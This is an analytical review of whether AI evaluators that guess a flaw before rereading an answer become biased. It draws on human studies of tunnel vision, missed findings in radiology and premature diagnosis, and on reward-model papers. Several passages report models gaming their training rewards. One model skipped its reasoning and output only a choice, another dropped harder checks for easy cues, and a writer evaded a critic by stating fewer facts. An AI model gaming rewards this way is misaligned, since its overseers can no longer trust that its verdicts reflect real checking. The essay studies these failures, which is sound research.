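The measures relate to both errors a guess-first evaluator might make. Reading ambiguous evidence as proof of guilt corresponds to over-confirmation. Choosing lines of investigation is closer to missing flaws, because people could pick only three, and each one they used on Briggs left fewer for the nephew. An evaluator isn't restricted to a fixed number, though its attention during the reread is also limited.

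O'Brien measured how far people leaned towards the suspect, so the experiment doesn't show that naming a suspect made them accuse the wrong person more often. Leaning towards a suspect isn't always wrong, especially when the police have just found a gun. People in the experiment also saw the exonerating evidence only after they had named someone, whereas a guess-first evaluator has already seen the whole answer when it guesses. That might make its guesses better, but it might also mean that nothing in the reread is new enough to change its judgement.

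### Reasons against the guess, and more guesses

The second experiment in *Prime Suspect*, again with a little over 100 people, tested two ways of reducing the bias. Some people named a suspect and then gave reasons why they might be wrong, a form of considering the opposite. Others named more suspects. Only giving reasons against the guess reduced the bias.

This is surprising, since considering several suspects seems like it should keep people from fixating on one. The case file may be part of the explanation, because halfway through it nobody but Briggs looks like a plausible culprit. Someone who has to name two more suspects has to pick people with alibis, and Briggs may look even guiltier next to them. By contrast, giving reasons against Briggs's guilt makes the reader deal with weaknesses in the case against him, such as the shop assistant's hesitation.

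The branch-and-rethink model picks one to three headings, so it often has more than one guess. More guesses should help it cover more of the real flaws. But if O'Brien's result applies here, they won't make it judge its top guess any more sceptically, particularly if it adds the others to fill up a list.

Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, give the effect size in O'Brien's research as about 0.6 standard deviations, which would put the average person in one group beyond roughly 73 per cent of the other. They say that later attempts to reduce bias by having people consider other scenarios had mixed results. Several of those studies could not test their remedy properly because the participants hadn't shown the bias, so giving people an obvious suspect evidently doesn't reliably produce tunnel vision.

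In their own experiment, Lenz and colleagues also compared naming a suspect with not naming one. They gave 293 current and future German police officers a case based on a real wrongful conviction. Half named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against that person, and the other half outlined two accounts of what might have happened. Everyone then learned that the prime suspect could not have reached the scene before 17:27, which left at most seven minutes to find two children, commit the crime and escape.

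The two groups rated the prime suspect's guilt about the same, but outlining accounts early on led officers to propose more next steps that focused on the evidence.

This experiment doesn't refute O'Brien, because the comparison group also wrote down guesses, and both of an officer's accounts could have featured the same man. The initial suspicion may also have been too weak. In a pilot study with 36 people, the average guilt rating was 51 out of 100 for the prime suspect and 41 for an unknown person, a difference too small to be reliable in a group that size. Still, the main experiment was larger than O'Brien's and found no effect on the judgement that mattered most.

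Simulated investigations offer weaker evidence. In the second of two studies in *Identifying Hypothesis Confirmation Behaviors in a Simulated Murder Investigation*, unsuccessful participants tended to settle on a suspect early and then gather support, while successful ones tended to consider several suspects. But the participants chose when to settle, so a lack of skill may have caused both the early settling and the failure, and making poor investigators wait might not help. In the first study, confirming behaviour didn't distinguish the successful participants from the unsuccessful ones.

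### Arguing for a guess

*Recipe for Bias* examines what happens when people expect someone to judge their work. In its first experiment, all 123 students named a suspect halfway through the file. O'Brien told some of them that they would record a short argument, which other people would rate for persuasiveness. Others expected O'Brien's team to judge either whether they had reached the right answer or whether they had followed good procedure. A control group had no special goal.

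Compared with the control group, the students who expected to persuade others read ambiguous evidence as pointing more towards the first suspect, suggested more lines of investigation about him, and shifted their general opinions further towards a theory of his guilt. The students with the other two goals were no different from the control group.

A second experiment, which had 96 participants and offered a $50 gift certificate for the best performance, found the same pattern on fewer measures. Nobody had to name a suspect this time, so preparing to persuade can increase the bias without an explicit early guess. Even with the certificate, people who were aiming for the right answer were no less biased than the control group, although O'Brien suspects the instructions in both experiments may not have made them feel accountable.

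An evaluator's prompt also sets a goal. The instruction "explain what is wrong with this answer" calls for a case against the answer, unlike "decide whether this step is correct." The students' results suggest that the first wording would make over-confirmation worse, but the students were thinking about an audience, and a model may respond to the wording for different reasons.

### Attachment to a guess and text in the input

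How much of this should apply to a language model depends on why people hold on to their guesses. One reason is that changing their minds can be embarrassing. O'Brien reviews research in which people who had committed to a decision looked for reasons to defend it. If that were the only reason, there would be little basis for expecting the same of a model that had just written a sentence about percentages.

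Personal investment can't easily be the whole explanation. Nobody in Russo's experiments had a stake in the restaurants, people looking at a blurred photograph don't have much pride invested in whether it shows a dog, and O'Brien's participants had no meaningful commitment to Briggs's guilt. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from how people process information once they have an idea in mind, and that part is more likely to have a counterpart in models.

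A written guess g affects a model because it joins the prompt x and the answer y in the input. For an ideal reasoner, g would make no difference to the probability of a flaw:

P(flaw | x, y, g) = P(flaw | x, y).

The evaluator produced the guess g from x and y, perhaps with some randomness, so g contains no new evidence about the answer. If the evaluator becomes more confident in a flaw because its input now includes the sentence "the percentages look wrong", it is counting its first impression twice.

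Real models are not ideal reasoners, so a guess can legitimately help them. Working out where a flaw might be takes computation, and writing down the result saves the model from repeating it. A change in the verdict alone therefore doesn't prove bias. The sign of bias would be a verdict that followed the guess whether or not the guess was right.

Language models may also have a source of bias that people don't have in the same form. They learn from human writing, where a writer who says "this calculation looks wrong" usually goes on to describe an error and less often shows that the calculation is fine. A model that states a suspicion could therefore go on to support it, even without anything resembling attachment to its guess. This is a conjecture, and training could counteract the bias. Most people in these experiments did the task once, but a developer can reward an evaluator for correct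 verdicts over thousands of examples, including cases where its first guess was wrong.

Models also allow a cleaner experiment than any of these. An experimenter can have the same model read the same answer many times, record its different guesses, and see whether the flaw it reports changes with the guess. They can also delete the guess and have the model reread the answer with no trace of it. O'Brien had to compare different people because a person who has named Bill Briggs can't return to the state they were in before naming him.

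## Studies of professionals who search for faults

Most people in the laboratory experiments were new to their task. Radiologists, family doctors and software reviewers have practised theirs for years, and their mistakes at work can do serious harm. Like AI evaluators, radiologists and software reviewers examine something finished, which may contain several faults or none. Research on these professions covers missed flaws much better than false alarms.

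### Looking for one thing and missing another

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on something else.

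An evaluator that guesses the flaw first may miss flaws it didn't anticipate, even though it can still see the whole answer when it rereads. Having the gorilla in view did not ensure that the radiologists noticed it. A language model has no eyes that could look in the wrong place, but a false citation can still be in its input without affecting its verdict.

Missing a gorilla may not matter, because radiologists have no reason to look for one. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested them with real disease instead. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules on a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. When asked afterwards, 66 per cent reported no sign of breast cancer and 30 per cent reported no swollen nodes. Neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would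 miss the mass.

Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists, with a list of five possible abnormalities that included a breast mass and swollen nodes. Only one missed the mass, and three missed the nodes. The mass was easy to see for radiologists who had breast masses in mind, so the two groups differed much as an evaluator that has guessed a flaw differs from one that hasn't.

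But the two groups differed in other ways. The second group worked online and read two scans rather than seven. More importantly, the first group was told only to mark nodules, so a radiologist who did just that had completed the task. An AI evaluator, by contrast, usually has to judge the whole answer, whatever flaw it guesses first.

In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe a study in which 37 radiologists were told that the patients in a set of abdominal scans were either liver donors or kidney donors, and were asked to report anything concerning. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but they were not significantly better at finding abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they found 44 per cent of the abnormalities. Concentrating on one place may therefore do less harm when the task still includes everything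 else, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

Hults and colleagues argue that most medical studies of inattentional blindness don't establish that it caused the errors. Many presented several unexpected objects, for example, and anyone who noticed the first might have started looking for more. The cause of an error could affect the remedy. In a meta-analysis of 74 samples, mostly from outside medicine, standard measures of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a more capable model would not necessarily be better at noticing flaws it didn't anticipate.

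Looking for something specific helps people find it. Hults and colleagues describe a study of 60 patients who had lesions on their MRI scans. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading found the lesions in 39 patients (65 per cent). Two radiologists who were looking for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (92.5 per cent).

These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier model of coverage. Suppose an evaluator finds 92.5 per cent of the flaws its guesses cover and 34 per cent of the others, the rate at which Williams and colleagues' first group found the breast mass. An undirected evaluator finds 65 per cent of all flaws. Guessing first then finds more flaws only if the guesses cover at least

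(0.65 − 0.34) / (0.925 − 0.34) ≈ 0.53

of them, compared with 0.43 in the invented example. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates come from different diseases and different kinds of scan. It also leaves out false alarms, since every patient had the condition in question.

### Missing a second fault after finding the first

Radiologists also miss abnormalities they are looking for, especially after finding another. They call this satisfaction of search, and psychologists now often call it subsequent search misses. *How did I miss that?* distinguishes this from missing something unanticipated, because the second target is usually the same type as the first. An evaluator would make this mistake if it found the miscalculation it had guessed and then overlooked a later one.

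The first finding may also be wrong. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search* that the effect is especially dangerous when a radiologist reports a harmless spot and then misses a tumour. The evaluator in the town population example made the same two mistakes.

In the standard experiment, radiologists read the same image with and without an added artificial nodule, and researchers compare how well they detect the abnormality already there. Early studies using X-ray film found that the added nodule made radiologists less accurate. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* repeated the experiment with 20 radiologists and 64 digital images, and found that the nodule did not affect accuracy. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017) describes the recent findings as a shift in threshold, meaning that radiologists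 become more reluctant to report anything, so they miss more abnormalities but also raise fewer false alarms. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a 2021 review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, says that the reason for the change is unclear.

The two patterns would call for different responses in an AI evaluator. If finding one flaw only made the evaluator more reluctant to report a second, a developer could ask it for the probability of each further flaw and use a lower cut-off, though this would produce more false alarms. If finding one flaw made the evaluator worse at telling other flaws from sound work, changing the cut-off would not restore that ability.

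Part of the apparent effect also comes from how researchers measured it. Many studies compared how often people found a hard target on its own with how often they found it after finding an easy one. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker et al., 2020) points out that this comparison leaves out the trials in which people found the hard target first. The hard target tends to be easiest to see in those trials, so leaving them out makes people look worse even if finding one target has no effect on finding the other. The paper also cites a radiology study in which the effect was significant only when the analysis left out those trials.

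Their correction works out how often people should find the hard target second if the first target makes no difference. In the version that Hollingworth and colleagues use, the expected rate is

hq / (hq + 1 − h),

where h is how often people find the hard target on its own, and q is how often they find the easy one first when they find both. In their experiment, 60 members of the public looked for faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. The values of h and q were about 0.58 and 0.88, which gives an expected rate of about 55 per cent. The actual rate was 46 per cent. The bias therefore explains about 3 of the 12 points by which people seemed to do worse, and the other 9 are a real effect.

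Hollingworth and colleagues also ran the experiment with 18 radiologists. The radiologists found 69 per cent of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 50 per cent of those that shared a picture with an easy one. So the effect is real in some tasks, although accuracy did not fall in the newer chest X-ray studies.

Researchers originally assumed that people stop looking too soon. Evidence from radiologists is mixed. In one early study, they spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. Members of the public who missed a hard face in the forest pictures had searched for about 13 seconds if they had already found an easy one and 16 seconds if they had found nothing. Those who generally kept searching for longer after a find showed less of the effect. Participants had to average 30 seconds a picture, which may have encouraged them to move on. A developer who limits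 how long an evaluator can spend on an examination might create a similar problem.

Another explanation is that finding one target makes people look for more of the same. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*. Participants found 52 per cent of lesions that appeared alone and 30 per cent of second lesions, with almost no difference between people with and without breast imaging experience. Novices found 37 per cent of second lesions that were the same kind as the first, but 19 per cent of those that were a different kind. Experienced readers found about 30 per cent of both. Experience seems to have kept them from looking only for more of the same, without helping them find more second lesions overall.

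Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, gave radiologists computer prompts that pointed to lung nodules. Even when the prompts were always correct, they did not reduce satisfaction of search. The radiologists also seemed to become more reluctant to report other abnormalities, perhaps because they searched for them less, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. An AI evaluator might likewise neglect the rest of an answer even when all its guesses are correct.

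### Students with hypotheses to test

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether a hypothesis has this narrowing effect on people analysing data. They gave students invented figures for the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a gorilla waving. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differ in their average number of steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded.

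In the comparison, 9 of the 14 students without a hypothesis found the gorilla (64 per cent), as did 5 of the 19 with one (26 per cent). Students without a hypothesis were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher write that they were almost five times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the results in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They found that the data are about six times more probable if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla than if it has no effect. Someone who initially gave the effect a 50 per cent chance of being real would raise that to about 86 per cent. The ratio falls to about three if the alternative also allows for a hypothesis helping people see the gorilla. They think the effect is plausible but could be anything from massive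 to minuscule.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that nobody can explore data without some expectation of what might matter. They also say that the gorilla is as irrelevant to the health data as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist, and that the experimenters distracted the students as a magician would. Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they were testing whether hypotheses distract people. The gorilla only showed whether a student had plotted the data, a basic step that can also reveal clusters and outliers.

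That is a good answer to the complaint about the gorilla. However, the students with hypotheses also had three more questions to answer, none of which required a plot. The extra work, rather than the hypotheses, may have distracted them. The experiment would have been more informative if the other group had also had three small tasks unrelated to any hypothesis.

Both explanations could apply to an evaluator, which has no particular reason to look at the false citation once it has checked the population figures. Felin and colleagues' first objection also applies, because an evaluator that writes down no guess may still have one, just as the readers in O'Brien's experiment who named no suspect may have had one in mind.

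### Settling on a diagnosis

Doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) summarises research finding that those hypotheses influence what doctors ask and how they interpret the answers. A doctor may skip an important check, or explain away an abnormal result that doesn't fit. Accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly is called premature closure, the medical error most like over-confirmation.

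Much of the evidence for premature closure comes from looking back at cases that went wrong. Hults and colleagues mention a patient diagnosed with tuberculosis who died of undiagnosed lymphoma. A reviewer who knows about the lymphoma may conclude that the doctors stopped too soon, based on signs that were much less clear at the time. Such reviews also leave out the patients whose quick diagnosis was correct. If doctors settled early in 80 per cent of all cases, reviewers would find premature closure in about 80 per cent of the errors even if settling early had caused none of them.

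In a randomised trial, Kostopoulou and colleagues asked 297 family doctors to diagnose nine simulated patients whose symptoms also partly fitted a more common condition. Each doctor read some background and the reason for the visit, then asked for more information. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking for more information. A second group gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of the possibilities they had not yet ruled out. They could then ask more questions or change their diagnosis. A control group saw no list.

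Doctors diagnosed 69 per cent of cases correctly with the early list, 65 per cent with the late list and 63 per cent with no list. The early list was significantly better than no list, producing about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, but the late list was not. This fits the idea that doctors are less open to suggestions once they have settled on an answer. However, the trial provides only weak evidence that the timing mattered, because accuracy with the two lists differed by four percentage points, the confidence intervals overlapped, and the lists themselves were different.

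Most wrong diagnoses in this trial would count as both kinds of error. A doctor who diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome in a patient with ovarian cancer reported a condition the patient didn't have and missed the cancer. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the list made doctors more sceptical of their favourite diagnosis or reminded them of the right one. Doctors asked about as many questions and took about as long with or without a list, so the list doesn't seem to have worked by making them investigate more.

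The result may not apply to an evaluator that writes several guesses of its own at the start. The early list came from a computer program, had 17 diagnoses on average, and always included the correct one. A model that writes its own guesses may leave out the real flaw every time. This difference might also explain why naming additional suspects did not help O'Brien's participants, who had to think of the suspects themselves after reading half the file.

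The headings in the branch-and-rethink model's prompt are more like the doctors' list, because they can lead the model to check for a kind of flaw it otherwise would not. However, "Information Accuracy" is much less specific than "ovarian cancer".

### Checklists and tests in software

A code review checklist is also a list of guesses about what could be wrong, although somebody writes it before seeing the code. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), twenty computer science students looked for defects in a Java program, half of them with a checklist. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how many false alarms they raised or how long they took.

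With ten people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. Even with equal totals, checklist users might have caught more of the defects on the list and fewer of the others, which is the trade-off that matters most for a guess-first evaluator.

In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked more experienced developers to review code that contained security vulnerabilities. One group had ordinary instructions, a second was told to consider security, and two more were told the same and given a checklist, which for one of them was tailored to the code. Telling developers to consider security greatly increased their chance of finding a vulnerability, but neither checklist led to a significant further improvement. A general instruction was apparently enough to make reviewers look for problems they already knew how to recognise.

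Checklists have not stopped radiologists from missing second abnormalities. *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) mentions an earlier study in which a checklist had no benefit, possibly because radiologists had to look away from the image to use it.

Software testers run a program rather than read it. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues reported in 1994 that testers mostly tried inputs the program should handle normally and seldom tried invalid ones, although expertise reduced the imbalance. A tester who enters only valid dates won't find out whether the program also accepts 31 February.

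Testers who try only normal inputs tend to miss flaws because they are checking cases that fit the belief that the program works. A guess-first evaluator starts from the assumption that something is wrong, so checking cases that fit that assumption can expose false alarms instead.

### Whose guess it was

Most of these professionals were not following their own guesses. Experimenters told the radiologists to look for nodules, Yanai and Lercher gave the students their hypotheses, and someone else wrote the software checklists. The family doctors formed their own first impressions, but presumably all of them did, so the trial had no comparison group without a guess.

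The errors are still informative, because inexperience can't explain why practising radiologists missed a nine-centimetre breast mass. The pressures were not fully realistic, though, since no patient's treatment depended on those readings. To find out whether guessing first causes such errors, researchers could ask half of a group of radiologists to write down a suspicion after a quick look, then ask everyone to report every abnormality in the same scans. The obvious suspicion would need to be wrong in some scans, so that the experiment could measure false alarms as well as missed abnormalities.

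## Benchmarks and ablations of guess-first reward models

Unlike most of those professionals, NVIDIA's branch-and-rethink model writes its own guesses about what might be wrong with an answer. Jiao and colleagues published the paper in October 2025 and last revised it in January 2026. They measured how often the model picks the better of two answers, and how much worse it does when they remove parts of the design. The results suggest that guessing first helps the model choose, but they provide little information about how often it reports imaginary flaws or overlooks real ones.

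### How the model reaches a verdict

The model compares two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. In the first turn it chooses one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as "Logical Reasoning" or "Safety Awareness". (The paper mentions nine criteria, but the printed prompt lists eight.) It then writes a short analysis of each answer, α₁ and α₂, looking for issues under those criteria only. Formally, it samples

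(C, α₁, α₂) ~ π(· | x, y₁, y₂),

where C is the set of chosen criteria and π is the model's probability distribution over what to write next. Call this first-turn text τ₁. In the second turn the model rereads both answers with τ₁ in its input and samples

τ₂ ~ π(· | x, y₁, y₂, τ₁),

which ends with a 1 or a 2 for the better answer.

The second prompt also gives the model an order of priorities. For factual and technical questions, correctness comes first, then process, then presentation. For creative writing, the user's intent comes first.

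Jiao and colleagues describe the second turn as a reread that tests the guesses. However, the printed prompt tells the model to apply the priorities to the first turn's findings, with no instruction to check whether those findings are true. A model that followed the prompt literally would rank its guesses by importance without checking them. Training might still teach it to check, since trusting false guesses would often make it pick the wrong answer.

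The guesses narrow what the model writes about. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of answers with subtle errors, the model chose 2.5 criteria per comparison on average, and it chose "Implementation Capability" for 94 per cent of coding tasks. Jiao and colleagues also had GPT-4o assign each sentence of the model's evaluations to a criterion. On coding tasks, over 75 per cent of the text concerned "Implementation Capability" or "Computational Precision", which left less than a quarter for every other kind of flaw. An evaluator that reads only once devoted about 25 per cent of its text to "Implementation Capability", but comparing two criteria with one probably exaggerates the difference.

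The paper's worked example is a request for a C++ function that takes a list of positive integers and returns, in order, those with no even digits. The model chose three criteria and found no critical issue in either program. In the second turn, it preferred the program with a working main function over the one whose main function was commented out. This shows that the model doesn't always invent a flaw when prompted to look for one. But because it hadn't guessed a flaw, the example can't show what it does when its guess is wrong.

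### What the training rewards

Jiao and colleagues started from two general-purpose models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and trained them on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. The reward for an attempt τ is

R(τ) = R_format(τ) + 10 × R_outcome(τ).

The format term is 0 if the attempt has the required structure and −100 if it doesn't. The outcome term applies only when the format is correct, and it is 0 if the model picks the right answer and −1 if it picks the wrong one. An attempt therefore earns 0, −10 or −100, whether or not the suspected flaws exist.

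The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same pair. It subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result to make everything in that attempt more or less likely. If six attempts pick the right answer and two pick the wrong one, the average reward is −2.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.33, so each correct attempt gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

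If one of the six correct attempts began by guessing a flaw that the losing answer didn't have, that guess would get the same 0.58 as everything else in the attempt. Training discourages false guesses that lead the model to pick the wrong winner, but it doesn't penalize a false guess that leaves the winner unchanged.

(The text of the paper says that both turns receive the same reward, whereas the pseudocode describes the first turn's reward as a format reward. If the pseudocode is right, the training puts even less direct pressure on the guesses.)

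Jiao and colleagues tried rewarding the first turn separately, using an indirect value calculated from the branching process. Average accuracy fell to 77.2 per cent for the smaller model and 79.9 per cent for the larger one, and the amount of computation nearly doubled. They explain that the first turn has no natural ground truth to compare with, so the rewards were rare and erratic. The training data recorded which answer people preferred, which can't show whether a particular guess was correct.

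In another ablation, which removed the format checks, the model learned to skip the reasoning and output only its choice. So the reward for choosing correctly was not enough to make the model keep guessing first.

### Benchmark results and ablations

Jiao and colleagues tested the model on three collections of paired answers, RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. Averaged over the three, the 8B model picked the better answer 82.6 per cent of the time and the 14B model 84.2 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for the best earlier evaluator they tested against, which has 32 billion parameters. The evaluators compared differ in training data as well as design, and some of the general-purpose models among them, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now very old.

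Ablations are more informative, because they change one part of the design at a time:

| Version | 8B average (%) | 14B average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Both turns merged into one | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Two turns, but no guess to direct the second | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| First turn only | 80.0 | 81.7 |

The comparison with the version that makes an undirected second pass comes closest to isolating the effect of the guess, because both versions read twice. Adding the guess raised accuracy by 1.3 points for the 8B model and 1.7 for the 14B model, which removes about a tenth of the larger model's wrong choices. The gain is modest, and the paper gives only one figure per version, so it's hard to know how much of the gain would hold across repeated training runs. But it appears at both sizes, in the direction expected from the argument for positive tests.

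Removing the second turn reduced performance the most. Jiao and colleagues explain that the first turn alone overemphasises minor flaws because the model never assesses the answer as a whole. If so, the second turn must reduce the influence of some guesses, which slightly eases the concern about over-confirmation.

Giving a flaw less weight is different from rejecting it. A model could rate a misspelt name as less serious than a wrong conclusion without correcting its false guess that the name is misspelt. The priorities in the second prompt would encourage this. Telling the two apart would require counting how many false guesses the model withdraws in the second turn.

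Jiao and colleagues also trained versions of the 14B model with three and four turns, but the extra rereading didn't help, and accuracy peaked at two turns. They suspect that a model that keeps checking starts to hallucinate subtle errors, but they don't report how many errors were hallucinated.

### Limits of pairwise accuracy

A test that asks only for the better of two answers can't separate false alarms from missed flaws. Suppose one answer in each pair is sound and the other is flawed. An evaluator reports a flaw in a share a of the sound answers, and fails to report one in a share m of the flawed answers. If it reports a flaw in just one of the two, it picks the other. If it reports flaws in both or neither, it picks at random. Assuming the two reports are independent, its accuracy is

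(1 − a)(1 − m) + ½[a(1 − m) + m(1 − a)] = 1 − (a + m)/2.

A score of 84.2 per cent means that the false-alarm rate a and the miss rate m add up to about 0.32. An evaluator might raise false alarms on 30 per cent of sound answers and miss 2 per cent of flawed ones, or raise false alarms on 2 per cent and miss 30 per cent, and its score would be the same. Real evaluators also weigh how serious the flaws are, which makes the score even less informative. An evaluator could find an imaginary flaw in every sound answer and still get a perfect score, provided it always found a worse flaw in the flawed answer it was compared with.

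Jiao and colleagues also do not report accuracy separately for pairs where the first guess was wrong. Suppose the first guess is right for 80 per cent of pairs and the model's overall accuracy is 84.2 per cent. If the model picks the winner in 95 per cent of the pairs where the guess is right, it does so in only 41 per cent of the others, which is worse than chance and would indicate a severe problem with over-confirmation. If it instead picks the winner in 86 per cent of the pairs where the guess is right, its accuracy on the others is 77 per cent, and it might have hardly any problem with over-confirmation.

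The full 14B model scores 2.5 points higher than the version with only the first turn, but this gain is also a net figure. Out of 200 verdicts, the reread in the second turn might correct six and spoil one, or correct 25 and spoil 20. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a way of training models on scientific questions that separates these changes. Its reward distinguishes wrong answers that become right after a critique, right answers that become wrong, answers that stay right, and answers that stay wrong. It would be easy to collect the same four counts for an evaluator's first leaning and final verdict.

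Comparing two answers may hide some of the harm, because a correct answer wrongly accused of a flaw can still beat a worse one. *Think-RM* points to a mismatch between pairwise verdicts and standard algorithms for training on human feedback, which need a score for each answer. If a guess-first evaluator were adapted to score single answers, the same false alarm could lead it to fail a correct answer.

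In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that using reward models to guide a model's reasoning can worsen its performance on simple questions. False alarms could cause this, because most answers to simple questions are already right, so an evaluator has more chances to reject a good one. But the finding concerns reward models in general, and other errors could also explain it.

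### The right winner for the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, looked at the reasons evaluators give. They took pairs of answers that human experts had compared and had GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points. Nineteen models then judged the same pairs and listed their reasons, and another model matched those reasons one to one with the experts' points. Each evaluator's score is the average share of the experts' points that it also raised.

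In one case, a user wanted adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second set, partly because the first left out the game's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second set, but it praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking any lengths. It raised none of the experts' four points, while OpenAI's o3 made the same choice and raised three. Across the test, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50 per cent lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 for reasons.

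Training on outcomes alone made the model's reasons worse. The model raised 25 per cent of the experts' points before training and 21 per cent after. On a separate set of creative writing, the share fell from 24 to 17 per cent. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent of the total. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model dropped harder checks because easier cues earned almost the same reward.

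The branch-and-rethink model's reward also depends only on format and outcome, so its guesses could degrade in the same way. Format checks would ensure that the headings are present, but not that the text under them is useful. The ablations suggest that the guesses haven't become entirely useless, since they still improve accuracy. Nobody seems to have compared the model's guesses with the flaws that human experts find.

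Wang and colleagues' score detects missed flaws better than false alarms. It counts how many of the experts' points a model recovers, and an invented flaw only takes up one of the five places in the model's list of reasons. A reason that matches no expert's point isn't necessarily false, because experts overlook things too.

As a remedy, they also tried multiplying the reward for the right choice by a reward for matching the experts' reasons. With Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy from 83.6 to 86.7 per cent on RM-Bench and from 70.0 to 79.1 per cent on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. The branch-and-rethink model built on Qwen3-14B scored 85.9 per cent on RM-Bench. The training data differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the designs, but it does show that a model can reach such a score without a separate guessing turn. The designs could also be combined, since expert explanations might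 supply the ground truth that Jiao and colleagues lacked when they tried to reward the first turn.

### Sending each guess to an outside checker

An evaluator can't confirm its own guess if something else decides whether the guess is right. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on that idea. One model writes an answer. A second model, the critic, names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input that a program would mishandle. An outside validator checks only that one thing. If the critic is right, it earns the reward. Otherwise, the first model does.

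The method starts from a simple observation. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so its correctness equals the lowest result on any of them:

min over c of R(s, a, c),

where R is 1 if answer a to prompt s meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. A critic that always named the weakest point would make a single check as good as checking everything.

For eight-sentence biographies written by an 8B model, checking every fact during training raised the share of correct facts to 86.7 per cent and took 439,000 calls to the validator. RLAC reached 88.9 per cent with 77,000 calls.

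The RLAC results also show how often the guesses were wrong, which the branch-and-rethink results do not. Late in training, about 60 per cent of the facts that the critic suspected were correct. The critic was still much better than chance, since only 11 to 18 per cent of the facts in the trained models' eight-sentence biographies were wrong. For programs, only around 40 per cent of its proposed tests exposed a real error. A critic can therefore guess much better than chance and still be wrong more often than right, so an evaluator that accepted every guess would raise many false alarms. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the writer ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

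These rates may be worse than those of an evaluator in ordinary use. The critic had to name a suspected flaw even when the answer had none, and it was matched against a writer that was learning to leave no flaws for it to find.

The validator doesn't catch flaws the critic misses. If it finds no error in the one fact the critic suspected, the whole biography gets the reward. The trained 8B model's biographies still contained three wrong facts on average, so many of those that passed probably had errors the critic hadn't pointed out.

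Wu and colleagues also ran the training with a critic that didn't learn. In the biography experiment, the share of its suspicions that were false rose to about 81 per cent, and the writer avoided detection partly by stating fewer facts. In the programming experiment, the share of its tests that exposed an error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent within three rounds. Having fewer errors to find as the writer improved is unlikely to be the whole explanation for this fall, because the critic that kept learning stayed above 39 per cent while its writer became better at programming.

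That is the closest anyone has come to observing the drop in coverage that the earlier model predicted, but Wu and colleagues measured how many guesses were right rather than how many flaws the guesses covered.

### Plans and criteria without a suspected flaw

An evaluator can also decide where to look without claiming that anything is wrong. EvalPlanner (Saha and colleagues, 2025) writes a detailed evaluation plan and then carries it out. Jiao and colleagues consider it similar in spirit to their own model, but note that its plans are open-ended, whereas their model must choose from a list. A plan to "recalculate the final population" directs the evaluator to the same place as a guess that the population is wrong, but commits it less to a conclusion before it checks.

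It is unclear from the benchmark figures that Jiao and colleagues collected which approach is better. EvalPlanner scored higher than the 14B branch-and-rethink model on RewardBench (93.8 per cent against 92.1) but lower on RM-Bench (82.1 against 85.9). It was well ahead on RM-Bench's hardest pairs (84.3 against 77.6), but it is built on a model with 70 billion parameters, so size may account for some of its lead.

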